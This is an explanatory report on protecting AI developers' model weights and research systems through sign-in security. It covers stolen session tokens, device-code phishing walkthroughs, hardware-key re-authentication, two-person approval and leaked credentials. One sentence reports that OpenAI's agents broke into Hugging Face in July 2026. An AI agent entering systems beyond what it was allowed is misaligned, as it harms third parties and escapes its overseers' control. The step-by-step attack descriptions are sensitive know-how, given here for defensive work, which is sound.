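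Infostealers are malware that copies passwords and session tokens from browsers in bulk. ID.nl describes Okta's analysis of a file of stolen data that somebody posted on Telegram on 2 August 2026 as a free sample to advertise a paid subscription. It held data from 5,871 infected computers, including 9,829 distinct session tokens for Google, 2,491 for Microsoft and 561 for Anthropic. Of the Anthropic tokens, 164 had not yet expired. Because the file was a sample, it shows only part of the trade. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) adds that such collections also contain API keys, the fixed passwords that programs use.

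Most of these tokens probably belonged to customers, not to employees of AI companies, but an employee's browser stores work tokens in the same way. *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (Markovic, October 2026) reported a campaign in which attackers used stolen sessions to enter work accounts.

### Device-code phishing

An attacker can also get a victim to approve a new session for him. Some devices, such as televisions and printers, have no convenient way to enter a password. The identity provider gives such a device a short code. The user enters it on a web page on her phone or laptop and signs in there, and the device receives the tokens. Okta's *Device code phishing* (2026) notes that companies also use this method for staff. An engineer might use it to sign in from a cluster machine that has no browser.

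Help Net Security's *How attackers turned a Teams meeting booking into a device code phishing trap* (2026) describes an attack on an employee at a construction company, which the security firm Huntress investigated:

1. The employee received an email from what looked like a senior executive at another construction firm, with a link to a page for booking a video call.
2. When the employee clicked "Continue", the attacker's server asked Microsoft for a device code. The page displayed the code as a "Booking Reference", with a countdown.
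3. Another click copied the code and opened Microsoft's real sign-in page.
4. The employee entered the code there and signed in.
5. Microsoft issued tokens to the attacker's server. The page said that verification was complete and sent the employee to a genuine booking site.

A FIDO2 key doesn't stop device code phishing, because the employee signs in on Microsoft's real page and the browser allows the signature. Huntress recommends phishing-resistant MFA as one of several measures, but blocking device codes altogether is what stops the attack.

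Microsoft documented the technique in *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025), which describes attackers sending fake invitations to Teams meetings. Okta cites researchers at Push Security who saw a fifteenfold rise in device-code attacks on Microsoft 365 users early in 2026. In May, IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime reports, warned about Kali365, a ready-made kit that lets less technical criminals carry out these attacks. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) reports that the company and its partners disrupted one of the largest services of this kind in September.

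Attacks continued after the disruption. Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes another kit, with lures in at least nine languages. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) describes a more damaging variant. Once a victim had approved the code, a script used the tokens to register a new Windows computer in the organisation's directory. Microsoft's system then issued that computer a long-lasting token, which keeps working after the victim changes her password and can satisfy rules that admit only registered devices. To remove the intruder, an administrator also has to delete the device.

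Huntress found 468 such devices in November 2026. Microsoft Defender raised an incident for only 25 of the 47 victims at organisations that had connected it to Huntress. All the rogue devices reported the same outdated version of Windows and no hardware identifiers, so administrators can search for those traits.

Another group of attackers has phoned employees since March 2026, posing as support staff and pressing them to reset their passwords on fake SSO pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* (2026). The callers also collected one-time codes and push approvals. Okta found that their kit could not get past phishing-resistant sign-in, so keys are still worth having even though device codes bypass them. Attackers have also adapted to the move away from passwords. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud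 compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes lures about passkeys that end with the attackers keeping lasting access and reading the victim's files and email. A developer introducing passkeys should tell staff in advance exactly how the genuine request will reach them.

### Tying a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a standard that Google developed, makes a copied token expire quickly and prevents the thief from renewing it. When the engineer signs in, her browser creates a private key and a public key. On Windows, Chrome protects the private key with the laptop's security chip (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). The website stores the public key and issues a session token that lasts, say, ten minutes. When the token expires, the site sends a challenge, the browser signs it with the private key, and the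 site issues another token without the engineer noticing.

A short token lifetime limits how much a thief can copy. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief with an eight-hour token can copy 3.6 terabytes, more than three times the size of a one-terabyte model. If the token lasts ten minutes, the thief can copy only 75 gigabytes, less than a third of the same model after compression to 250 gigabytes.

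Browser support is still limited. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced public availability in Chrome 146 on Windows and promised macOS support in a later release, though Rubery gives the first version as 145. The feature has been on by default for users of Google's office software in Chrome on Windows since 28 May 2026, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Every other website has to add support itself. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (Rubery, 2025) describes an option that helps with SSO by letting sites that share a sign-in system also share keys. In a browser without DBSC, a site has to fall back on an ordinary token, so a developer should check which of the two its researchers' Macs use.

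After its breach, Okta chose a simpler form of binding that requires administrators to sign in again if their session moves to a different network. This needs no special browser, but it is weaker than binding the session to a private key, because an attacker may be able to send traffic through the victim's network.

For programs, an OAuth extension called DPoP does a similar job. The program signs each request with a private key, so a copied access token is useless without that key.

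### Device checks and shared revocation signals

An identity provider can also refuse any machine that doesn't present a company laptop's certificate. This check can fail if a user's approval is enough to register a computer, because an attacker can trick her into approving his, as the rogue registrations of November 2026 showed. Huntress advises organisations to limit who may add devices and to require MFA for adding them. Larkmoor goes further and admits only laptops with a certificate from its own issuing CA, which an attacker's computer cannot get.

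Revocation signals tell applications to end sessions that are already open. Suppose a researcher reports malware on her laptop at 10:00 and an administrator disables her account at 10:05. The experiment tracker started her session at 09:00 and will not contact the identity provider again until 17:00. Under the OpenID Shared Signals standard, the identity provider sends the tracker a signed message at 10:05, and the tracker ends her session. Without that message, whoever has her token keeps access for almost seven more hours.

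The identity provider and the application both have to support the standard. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board still classed Shared Signals and DPoP as emerging standards and urged cloud providers to implement them. A developer should therefore check each application by disabling a test account and timing how long its open session lasts.

| What the attacker does | Device-bound session | Company-laptop check | Short lifetime | Revocation signal |
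|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a token to another machine | Prevents renewal | Stops it if the application checks every request | Limits the time | Ends access once someone notices |
| Works through the victim's own browser | No help | No help | Little help, since she will sign in again | Ends access once someone notices |
| Tricks her into approving a device code | No help, because the session starts on the attacker's machine | Stops it, unless the attacker can register a machine | Little help if he has a refresh token | Ends access once someone notices |
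| Forges an assertion | No help | Stops it if the application checks the laptop itself | No help | No help until the company replaces the signing key |

Larkmoor blocks device codes for everyone. Microsoft customers with a suitable licence can do this through Microsoft's access policies. The block causes Larkmoor little disruption because its engineers get their SSH certificates by signing in on their laptops and never need to sign in from a cluster machine.

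### What to connect first

Larkmoor first secures the identity provider under its tier 4 rules. It then connects systems in order of what an impostor could take from them.

| Order | System | Why it comes here | Older ways in that must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage | It holds the weights, checkpoints and training data | Access keys issued to individual users |
| 2 | Cluster access | Anyone who can run a job can read what the job reads | SSH keys copied to individual servers |
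| 3 | Code repositories | Edited training code runs with the job's access | Personal access tokens |
| 4 | Experiment trackers | They record results and often store copies of checkpoints | Password accounts, API keys in scripts |
| 5 | Notebooks | Researchers use them to run code on the cluster from a browser | Links that contain an access token |
| 6 | Data-labelling vendors | Their staff see little, but can alter examples that reach the training data | Accounts that several people share |

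The order of trackers and notebooks is debatable. Larkmoor's tracker is an outside service, but its notebooks run inside the cluster, so connecting the cluster already protects most of what they can reach. A company whose notebooks connect directly to storage should move them up to second.

Vendors raise a separate problem because their staff are not in the developer's directory. The developer can accept sign-ins from the vendor's identity provider, and the vendor then removes the accounts of staff who leave. But an intruder who stole the vendor's signing key could enter the developer's labelling tool. Larkmoor instead gives its 30 contractors accounts in its own identity provider and sets each account to expire when the contract ends.

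OpenAI has described a setup with some of the same parts. According to McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company used Microsoft's Entra ID in 2024 to authenticate users of its research systems and an internal tool called AccessManager to grant temporary access. It also restricted outgoing network traffic and required several people to approve access to unreleased weights. These additional controls matter because Microsoft holds Entra ID's signing keys. The description came from OpenAI and gave few details, so it doesn't show how well the controls worked.

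### The local account beside the SSO button

Connecting an application to SSO often leaves its old accounts in place. Suppose Larkmoor's experiment tracker used its own passwords for two years before the company connected it to SSO. The sign-in page now has an SSO button, but the old password form is still below it.

1. When an engineer installed the tracker, she created an account called tracker-admin and put its password in a setup script.
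2. The script is still in a code repository that 240 people can read.
3. Malware on one researcher's laptop copies the repository.
4. The intruder finds the password, ignores the SSO button and signs in through the form. The tracker does not ask for a hardware key.
5. The intruder downloads every checkpoint that researchers have uploaded to the tracker.

The identity provider did not handle the login, so its log has no record of it. Disabling the engineer's SSO account when she leaves would not disable tracker-admin, which is a separate account. Okta's business is SSO, but its own breach began in much the same way, with a password for a service account that existed inside its support system and could be used without SSO.

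To close the gap, Larkmoor turns off the password form and exports the full list of accounts from each application. It deletes every account that does not match a current employee in the identity provider or a program with a named owner. It also revokes the access tokens and SSH keys that users created before the change, because these often keep working after the password form is turned off.

Larkmoor keeps one local administrator account in most applications, because a failure of the identity provider could otherwise lock out the people who need to repair it. Each account has a long random password sealed in a safe, and any use of the account alerts the security team. The service that holds the decryption keys for the weights has no such account, so if the identity provider fails, nobody at Larkmoor can copy the weights until it is working again.

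## Asking for authentication again before privileged actions

With single sign-on, an engineer can touch her hardware key at 09:00 and use a dozen systems until the evening. This is convenient for reading experiment results. But if someone uses her account to request a copy of the frontier weights at 16:30, the morning login shows only that she was present seven and a half hours earlier. Since then, someone else may have used her unlocked laptop or copied her session token.

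Re-authentication means proving identity again during an existing session. Step-up authentication is re-authentication with a stronger method, which a system requires because of what the user is about to do. Both reduce what a thief can do with a stolen session, but they don't stop employees from abusing access they are entitled to. Someone like Linwei Ding would pass the check by touching his own security key.

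### Which actions need a fresh proof

A privileged action is one that could expose, copy or alter a sensitive artefact or the controls around it. An AI developer's list should include at least these:

- Reading or copying weights. The rule has to cover small reads too, because, as RAND points out, an engineer could rerun code that reads a single weight until it had returned all of them.
- Exporting a dataset from the research environment. The company cannot recall customers' conversations once they are outside.
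- Changing access rules. An intruder who gives his own account permission no longer needs the stolen session.
- Disabling or deleting logs, which investigators need in order to find out what else an intruder did.
- Releasing a decryption key.
- Altering the training pipeline, meaning the code, data and settings that produce the model.

RAND's category of sensitive interactions covers most of these actions, but not dataset exports, because its study dealt only with model weights. RAND also calls for recording every sensitive interaction in a log that accepts new entries but no edits, so that an intruder who turns off logging at least leaves a record of doing so.

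The list of actions that require authenticating again should stay short, because every addition means more prompts. Opening a dashboard or querying a released model doesn't belong on it. A rough test for including an action is whether the security team would investigate if it learned that someone else had performed it in the engineer's name.

### How a service demands a stronger sign-in

Suppose a Larkmoor researcher signs in at 09:00 with the passkey on her laptop, which is enough for tier 2 actions. At 11:20 she wants to run code on a frontier checkpoint, a tier 3 action that requires her hardware key.

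1. Her research tool sends the request to the checkpoint service with an access token. The token records when she last authenticated (09:00) and how (a laptop passkey).
2. The service compares this with its rule, which is a hardware key within the last 60 seconds, and refuses. Its reply includes the method it will accept and the maximum age of the sign-in.
3. The tool passes these requirements to the identity provider.
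4. The identity provider asks for the hardware key, even though she already has a session. She touches the key and enters its PIN.
5. The identity provider issues a new access token, which records a hardware-key sign-in at 11:20:15 and expires a few minutes later.
6. The tool repeats the request. The service checks the method and time again, looks up whether she may use that checkpoint, and starts the job.

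RFC 9470, a 2023 extension to the OAuth standard, defines the refusal in step 2 and how the tool passes it on. Without a common format, engineers would have to write separate code for each service that can refuse.

The second check in step 6 is necessary because an identity provider that doesn't support the extension may ignore the requirements and issue an ordinary token. The service also has to do the checking itself, because if only the web page in front of it requires a touch, an attacker with a token can skip the page and send requests directly to the service.

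Developers can easily confuse the age of the sign-in with the lifetime of the token. If the identity provider issues a token that lasts an hour and the service checks only whether the token has expired, one sign-in allows privileged actions for an hour. The service has to compare the recorded sign-in time with the current time at every privileged request.

Even a correct check shows only that she authenticated recently. For the next 60 seconds, malware in her browser could use the same token to open a different checkpoint. A narrower permission would name the checkpoint and the job, work once, and expire after a minute or two if unused. Larkmoor issues these permissions for tier 4 actions.

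### Cloud rules, SSH keys and temporary rights

Some cloud providers let customers test the age of a sign-in without building a step-up service. In Amazon's cloud, this rule lets a user decrypt with a given key only if the user passed MFA less than 300 seconds ago:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "THE-KEY-THAT-PROTECTS-THE-WEIGHTS",
  "Condition": {
    "NumericLessThan": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthAge": "300"}
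  }
}
```

A user can get around this rule if any other rule allows decryption without the condition. A rule that denies access is stronger because it overrides every rule that allows it. But a rule that denies requests whose MFA is more than 300 seconds old misses requests that carry no MFA age, such as those made with a long-lived access key. To deny those too, the administrator has to use `NumericGreaterThanIfExists`, which also matches when the age is missing.

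A bigger limitation for a company with single sign-on is that Amazon's test only counts MFA that Amazon performed. Users who sign in through an outside identity provider have no record of this, so the stricter denial would lock out all of Larkmoor's engineers. Larkmoor's own service instead checks for a recent touch before requesting temporary cloud credentials. Amazon issues these credentials for at least 15 minutes, so the check cannot enforce a 60-second limit, which is one reason Larkmoor runs its own key service for frontier weights.

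SSH needs care because it authenticates an engineer only when she connects. If her private key is in a hardware key, she touches it to log in and can then run commands all day without touching it again. Her SSH program can also open several terminal windows over one connection, and only the first needs a touch.

To require a touch for each privileged command, Larkmoor accepts these commands only through a separate account. Each command opens a new connection, runs and disconnects, and a server setting limits every connection to one session. OpenSSH permits certificates that waive the touch, so Larkmoor also has to make sure that its SSH certificate authority never issues one. It has to switch on the PIN requirement separately.

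Time-limited elevation removes administrator rights from people who aren't using them. An engineer who is eligible for a powerful role activates it when she needs it, for a set period such as an hour, and then loses it automatically. Someone who steals her session at any other time gets only her ordinary access.

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management tool can require a written reason, MFA and a colleague's approval before it activates a role. Its basic MFA setting may accept MFA that the user completed earlier in the session, so someone with a stolen session might activate the role without touching a security key. A company can prevent this by linking the role to an access policy that requires a new sign-in every time. Even then, Microsoft allows five minutes between prompts to allow for differences between clocks, so a developer who relies on that setting would not meet a 60-second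 rule.

The changes she made with the role remain after it expires. An intruder who holds administrator rights for ten minutes can create a second account or grant the first one permanent rights. Larkmoor therefore alerts its security team whenever someone creates an account or grants a permission during an elevation.

### How recent is recent enough

At SL2, RAND asks for FIDO or hardware-key authentication either for every sensitive interaction or for those that occur more than a short period (for example, 60 seconds) after the last authentication. Continuing to work during that period does not extend it.

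NIST sets time limits for whole sessions, whatever kinds of action the user takes in them. Its 2025 guidelines distinguish an overall limit, counted from sign-in, from an inactivity limit, which restarts whenever the user does something.

| Level | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
| AAL2 | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| AAL3 | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |

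After an inactive period at AAL2, a password or fingerprint can be enough to resume the session. AAL3 requires the full sign-in again.

An inactivity limit protects an engineer who leaves her laptop open at lunch. It is much weaker against someone who has copied her token, because a script that requests a page every ten minutes keeps the session active. The overall limit still ends the session, but only after 12 hours, which is longer than most working days. The screen lock that RAND recommends at SL1, which starts after about 60 seconds, can stop a person at her desk but doesn't protect against a copied token either.

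NIST's limits are compatible with RAND's 60-second limit because most of what people do in a session is routine. A developer can use a 12-hour session for routine work and apply the 60-second limit only to privileged actions.

### Forty privileged actions in one day

An infrastructure engineer might perform 40 privileged actions in a day, in eight bursts of five with an hour's break after each burst. The actions in a burst are 25 seconds apart, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 seconds.

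If every action needs its own touch, she touches her key 40 times a day. With a 60-second window, the first touch covers the actions at 0, 25 and 50 seconds. The action at 75 seconds needs a second touch, which also covers the last action, so she needs two touches per burst and 16 for the day. A 15-minute window covers a whole burst, so she needs eight touches. With a 12-hour window, she needs only one.

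For comparison, Anthropic requires employees with privileged cloud identities to authenticate again after one hour, according to its February 2026 risk report. That interval would also mean eight touches here, since each burst starts more than an hour after the previous touch.

Suppose a thief has copied her session but can't touch her key. The table shows how long he can perform privileged actions, and how much he could copy in a single window over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

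| Rule | Touches per day | Useful time after each touch | Useful time per day | Data per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 40 | None | None | None |
| 60 seconds | 16 | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 7.5 GB |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 112.5 GB |
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 hour | 8 hours | 450 GB |
| 12 hours | 1 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 5.4 TB |

The one-hour window is a poor choice for this engineer because it requires as many touches as the 15-minute window and gives the thief four times as long. In one hour-long window, he could copy a one-terabyte model compressed to 250 gigabytes. With the 15-minute window, he would need three of her bursts of work. Someone who works steadily instead of in bursts would notice the shorter window, because it could mean four prompts an hour.

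Anthropic is less exposed than that row suggests, because it limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments and rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. The thief would need a foothold on an approved network as well as the token.

The figures depend on what the thief copied. If he copied only the access token from step 1 of the checkpoint example, that token still records the 09:00 sign-in, so her later touches don't help him. If he copied her session with the identity provider, he can request a new access token after each touch, and it will carry the time of that touch.

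They also assume that copying stops when the window closes. Many storage systems check permission only when a download starts, so a thief who starts a download in the last second of a 60-second window could copy the whole model. Larkmoor's storage system sends checkpoints in small parts and checks permission before sending each one.

The engineer can get the protection of the first row with fewer touches if she can submit her actions as one list. She usually knows at the start of a burst which five actions she will take. She touches the key once, and the service carries out only those five. This takes eight touches a day, and an attacker with a copied session has no open window to use. It doesn't work when the second action depends on the result of the first, so Larkmoor keeps the 60-second window in tier 3 for exploratory work.

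### The case against frequent prompts

The extra touches take little time. If each takes five seconds, 40 a day take three minutes and 20 seconds, and eight take 40 seconds. Critics of frequent prompts worry more about attention than about time.

Microsoft warns administrators that asking for credentials often can backfire, because users who get used to entering them without thinking may do the same on a malicious page. By default, Microsoft uses a rolling 90-day window before ordinary users have to sign in again. The networking company Tailscale made a similar argument in *Frequent reauth doesn't make you more secure* (2025), preferring a check just before a sensitive action to sessions that expire on a schedule.

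Part of this argument is weaker for a company that uses only FIDO2, because an attacker gains nothing when an employee touches her security key on a fake page. Habit still matters when the attacker gets her to the genuine sign-in page, as in device-code phishing, or when malware on her laptop makes the request. The Uber contractor who gave in to repeated prompts shows that people may approve a prompt just to get rid of it.

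An engineer who touches her security key 40 times a day does so about 9,200 times in a working year of 230 days. If malware makes one of those requests, she has to pick it out from thousands of others, and the key blinks the same way for all of them. Cutting the touches to eight a day still leaves 1,840 a year, which is too many for anyone to examine each one with suspicion, so reducing the number of prompts is not enough on its own.

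Defenders of re-authentication reply that prompts should depend on the risk of an action instead of the time elapsed. They would let people read email and dashboards for long periods without interruption, but ask for a touch when someone tries to copy weights. Because the prompt then comes directly after something the engineer chose to do, a prompt at any other time is suspicious. RAND's 60-second rule is compatible with this approach because its time limit applies only to sensitive interactions.

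A request from a new network, at an unusual hour or for an unusual amount of data can also justify an extra prompt. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) mentions risk-based checks when a session starts, using features of Microsoft's identity service. Risk scoring should add prompts but never remove the ones that protect weights. If a system skipped the touch for low-risk requests, it would not require one from an attacker working through the engineer's own laptop during office hours, because his requests would look normal.

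The critics' argument probably holds for routine sign-ins but not for privileged actions. However, the evidence on both sides is mostly practitioners' experience. Larkmoor could collect better evidence by having its security team occasionally trigger a harmless request that an engineer did not make and count how many people touch the key.

### What a touch does not prove

Touching a security key shows that someone was present when it signed, but not that they saw, understood or wanted the action that followed. In ordinary WebAuthn, the data that the key signs doesn't describe the action.

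Malware can take advantage of this with some patience:

1. It waits until the engineer asks to open a checkpoint for her own work.
2. It holds back her request and sends the server a request to export a dataset.
3. The server sends a challenge. Her browser asks her to touch her key, which is what she expects.
4. She touches it, and the server exports the dataset.
5. The malware shows an error message. She tries again, touches the key a second time, and this time gets her checkpoint.

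Malware can trick a user into touching her security key twice for what looks like one action, and most people would blame the network for the second request. Requiring a touch for every action limits the malware to one action each time it deceives her, which is a real improvement over a window in which privileged actions need no further touch. However, that one action could still be copying the full weights.

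A similar problem arises over SSH. Some engineers let a remote server send signature requests back to the key on their laptop, so that they can log in from that server to another. An intruder who controls the first server can send requests too, and the engineer sees only a blinking light. Larkmoor turns this feature off.

The first version of WebAuthn had an option for showing the text of a transaction on the authenticator and signing it. Browsers didn't adopt it, and the next version dropped it. A company can get part of the same protection by showing the request on a second device, such as a managed phone, which the malware on the laptop does not control. Larkmoor also sends the engineer a message after every privileged action. The message comes too late to stop a copy, but she would learn within a minute that her account had exported a dataset she hadn't requested.

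For the most damaging actions, the better protection is to have another person read the request on another machine.

### A second person's approval

Second-party approval requires another authorised person to agree before an action goes ahead. If Larkmoor wanted to copy its weights to a new data centre, under RAND's SL3 several people would have to approve this and fix the number of copies in advance.

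1. A tier 4 engineer enters which weights she wants to copy, how many times, where to and why.
2. The server computes a digest of the request and includes it in the challenge. She signs with her dedicated hardware key.
3. A second tier 4 member opens the request on his own laptop, which fetches it directly from the server. If he agrees, he signs with his own dedicated key.
4. The head of security does the same.
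5. The storage system checks that the signatures come from three different people and that the request has not changed since they signed it. It then makes the agreed number of copies.
6. The permission ends when the copying does, or after four hours if nobody has used it.

Because the challenge includes the digest, each signature is valid only for that request. If malware on the first engineer's laptop had changed the destination, the other two would see the wrong address on their own screens. They could still miss the error, so Larkmoor's form shows the destination's name from the company's list of sites and marks any address that isn't on the list.

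Approval works only if approvers have time to read the requests. If each of the 40 people in tier 3 performed 40 privileged actions a day and a colleague had to approve every one, the 1,600 requests would take almost 27 hours a day to read at one minute each. People would start to approve without looking, the same failure that critics of frequent prompts expect from touches. Larkmoor therefore requires approval in tier 3 for exporting data and for changing data or code, but not for running a job whose output is already limited.

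A junior engineer may find it hard to refuse her manager's request, and two friends may approve each other's requests out of courtesy, so Larkmoor picks the approver at random from those on duty outside the requester's reporting line. The security team also reviews a random sample of approved requests each week, a check similar to the manual monitoring that RAND recommends at SL3.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

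Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) recommends that no one have persistent access to production-critical environments. Instead, staff should ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic noted that major technology firms already worked this way and that small AI labs could afford to.

In May 2025 it reported that it had put such a system in place for model weights, as part of more than 100 new security controls. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to the weights must:

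- authenticate with a physical security key
- write a justification
- get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request.

The permission then expires automatically. By February 2026, the company required a second employee's approval for other sensitive resources as well, and only devices that it managed and had explicitly approved could authenticate to systems containing the weights.

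These controls combine most of what this kind of protection needs, and requiring approval at the time of the request is better than relying on a list approved months ago. However, Anthropic excludes what it calls sophisticated insiders from these protections. It defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so it doesn't claim to stop employees who are entitled to use the approval system. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a developer that copied Anthropic's published controls could not assume it had reached SL3.

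The 2025 document also lists work still to do, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An attacker needs only one exception to get around a control. For code changes, Anthropic requires extra reviews in some cases and uses its model Claude to help review routine ones. This reduces the work for human approvers, but changes to less sensitive files may get less human scrutiny, so a developer has to identify correctly which files are sensitive.

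OpenAI's AccessManager approves access to resources instead of individual actions. A policy for each resource determines who may approve a request. Access to storage that holds weights needs approval from more than one party and lapses after a set period unless someone renews it. Merging code into the branch that OpenAI deploys on its research infrastructure also needs several approvals.

Engineers often get more access than they need because they can't work out which role to request and ask for a broad one. In 2024 OpenAI used GPT-4 in the tool to suggest narrower roles when someone searched for a resource. People still had to make each request and, where the policy required it, approve it, which limits the damage from a bad suggestion. OpenAI also said it sometimes allows exceptions for research, with other controls to compensate.

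OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists MFA, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company rebuilt parts of its research environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the changes included reducing standing privileges, which are rights that people or programs hold even when they aren't using them.

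| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What a second person approves | Each request for access to weights | Each grant of access to storage holding weights |
| Written reason | Required | Not mentioned |
| Fresh touch of a hardware key | Required for weights | Not mentioned |
| Expiry | Automatic, length unpublished | Automatic, length unpublished |
| Published re-authentication interval | One hour for privileged cloud identities | None |

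The companies' own accounts are the only source here, and they don't show whether either company meets RAND's 60-second rule. Anthropic's published interval is 60 times as long, but it applies to cloud identities in general, and the company may require more frequent touches when someone works with weights. Both companies have reason to keep such details private, since an attacker who knew how long a grant lasts could plan around it.

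More checks may follow, though they will be hard to see from outside. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, sets a target of July 2027 for a major hardening of the company's internal systems. By January 2027, Anthropic also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of insider threats. This monitoring could catch a request to copy weights or data that two tired people approved without reading, provided someone acts on the alert before the copy leaves the company's systems.

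### Larkmoor's rules

Larkmoor had left two actions out of its original tiers. It now puts dataset exports in tier 3 and disabling logs in tier 4.

| Action | Fresh proof | Approval | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on a frontier checkpoint | Hardware key within 60 seconds, or one touch for a listed batch | None | The project's checkpoints, with limited output |
| Exporting a private dataset | Hardware key for each export | One other person | One dataset and one destination, for an hour |
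| Changing data or code for a frontier run | Hardware key for each change | One other person | That exact change |
| Copying full weights | Dedicated key for each request | A tier 4 member and the head of security | An agreed number of copies, for four hours |
| Releasing a decryption key | Dedicated key for each release | One tier 4 member | One named use, for 15 minutes |
| Changing access rules | Dedicated key for each change | One tier 4 member | That exact change, after 24 hours if it affects the code guarding the weights |
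| Disabling a log | Dedicated key for each request | One tier 4 member | One log, for 30 minutes, after which it restarts |

A second log, on a system the requester cannot administer, records every request to disable the first log. Ordinary sessions last up to 12 hours in every tier, with a 15-minute inactivity limit above tier 1, so most of Larkmoor's 400 employees never notice the stricter rules.

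The checks in the table work only if a person can respond to the prompt. A training job that saves a checkpoint at 03:00 can't touch a security key. If an engineer gets around this by leaving her own credentials with the job, anyone who finds them can use them without passing any of these checks.

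## Giving training jobs and AI agents credentials

A training run that crashes at 03:00 has to load its last checkpoint before it can continue, and nobody is there to touch a security key. Keeping someone on duty to touch one wouldn't help much, because they couldn't tell whether a request came from the job or from an intruder's program.

Engineers often give a job access by storing a secret, such as a password, private key or API key, where the job can read it. OpenAI has pointed out that researchers can't train new models unless the weights are on research infrastructure, which makes the credentials for that infrastructure a target.

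### How a stored key gets around the hardware keys

Suppose a Larkmoor engineer writes a script that tests each new frontier checkpoint overnight. She creates a storage key that can read every checkpoint, sets it to last a year, and pastes it into the script. Larkmoor lets only 40 people run code on frontier checkpoints, and each of them must touch a hardware key first. But 240 people can read the repository that holds the script, and the storage system will accept the storage key from any of them without a touch or a PIN. If one of them uses it to read checkpoints at 03:00, the log will show only that the overnight test read some checkpoints, as it does every night.

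Stored keys also end up in notebooks, error logs and backups, and a key deleted from a script stays in the repository's history. The security firm Wiz checked Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI firms and found that 65% had leaked secrets in public repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Top AI Companies Are Leaking API Secrets On GitHub, Says Wiz* (2025). Some of the secrets were in deleted repositories and developers' own copies of a company's code, which most scanners don't check, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*.

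### The Microsoft link that was valid until 2051

In 2020 Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a SAS token, a signed permission that works for anyone who has the link. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link covered the whole storage account instead of one folder, so it also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. These included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 Teams messages from 359 employees. The link also granted full control, so a stranger could have overwritten or deleted the files.

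The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, 1,069 days after the first version appeared on GitHub.

The ability to overwrite files was probably the more serious risk. The models were in a format that can run code when someone loads the file, so an attacker could have infected everyone who downloaded them from a source they trusted. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. But Wiz had found the link by scanning the internet for badly configured storage, and anyone else could have done the same.

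Administrators had little chance of noticing, because the user's browser creates this type of token by signing it with the storage account's key, and the cloud service keeps no record of it. To cancel one token, the company has to replace the key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. For temporary sharing, Wiz recommends another type of token that Microsoft limits to seven days. That would be inconvenient for a public download that people use for years, so the better remedy here is a separate storage account that contains only public files.

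### The Hugging Face tokens

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, for Hugging Face access tokens left in public code. They tested each token with a request that returns its owner's name and permissions, and found 1,681 that still worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*).

The tokens opened accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those could change an organisation's files. The researchers could have altered Meta's Llama 2 models, and created a test repository in Meta's account to prove it. They could also have changed 14 popular datasets or copied more than 10,000 private models, though the count doesn't measure how valuable those models were.

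Hugging Face had already withdrawn an older type of token that belonged to a whole organisation. Its servers no longer accepted these tokens for changing files, but only the software on users' own computers blocked them from reading files. Lanyado made a small change to that software and downloaded a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face has since closed the gap. A developer that retires a credential should therefore check that the server rejects it.

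### Working keys inside training data

The training data itself can contain credentials. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files in all. Truffle Security, the company that ran the search, found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread across 6,003 datasets. They included:

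- 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access
- 223 GitHub tokens that could change any code their owners could change
- 8,557 keys for service accounts in Google's cloud, across 3,811 projects.

Much of this material was probably code and text that people had copied without noticing the keys. In one case, someone pasted code containing an Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation went into a public dataset, and copies of that dataset spread the key to about 18 places. The key was connected to a Brazilian lending company.

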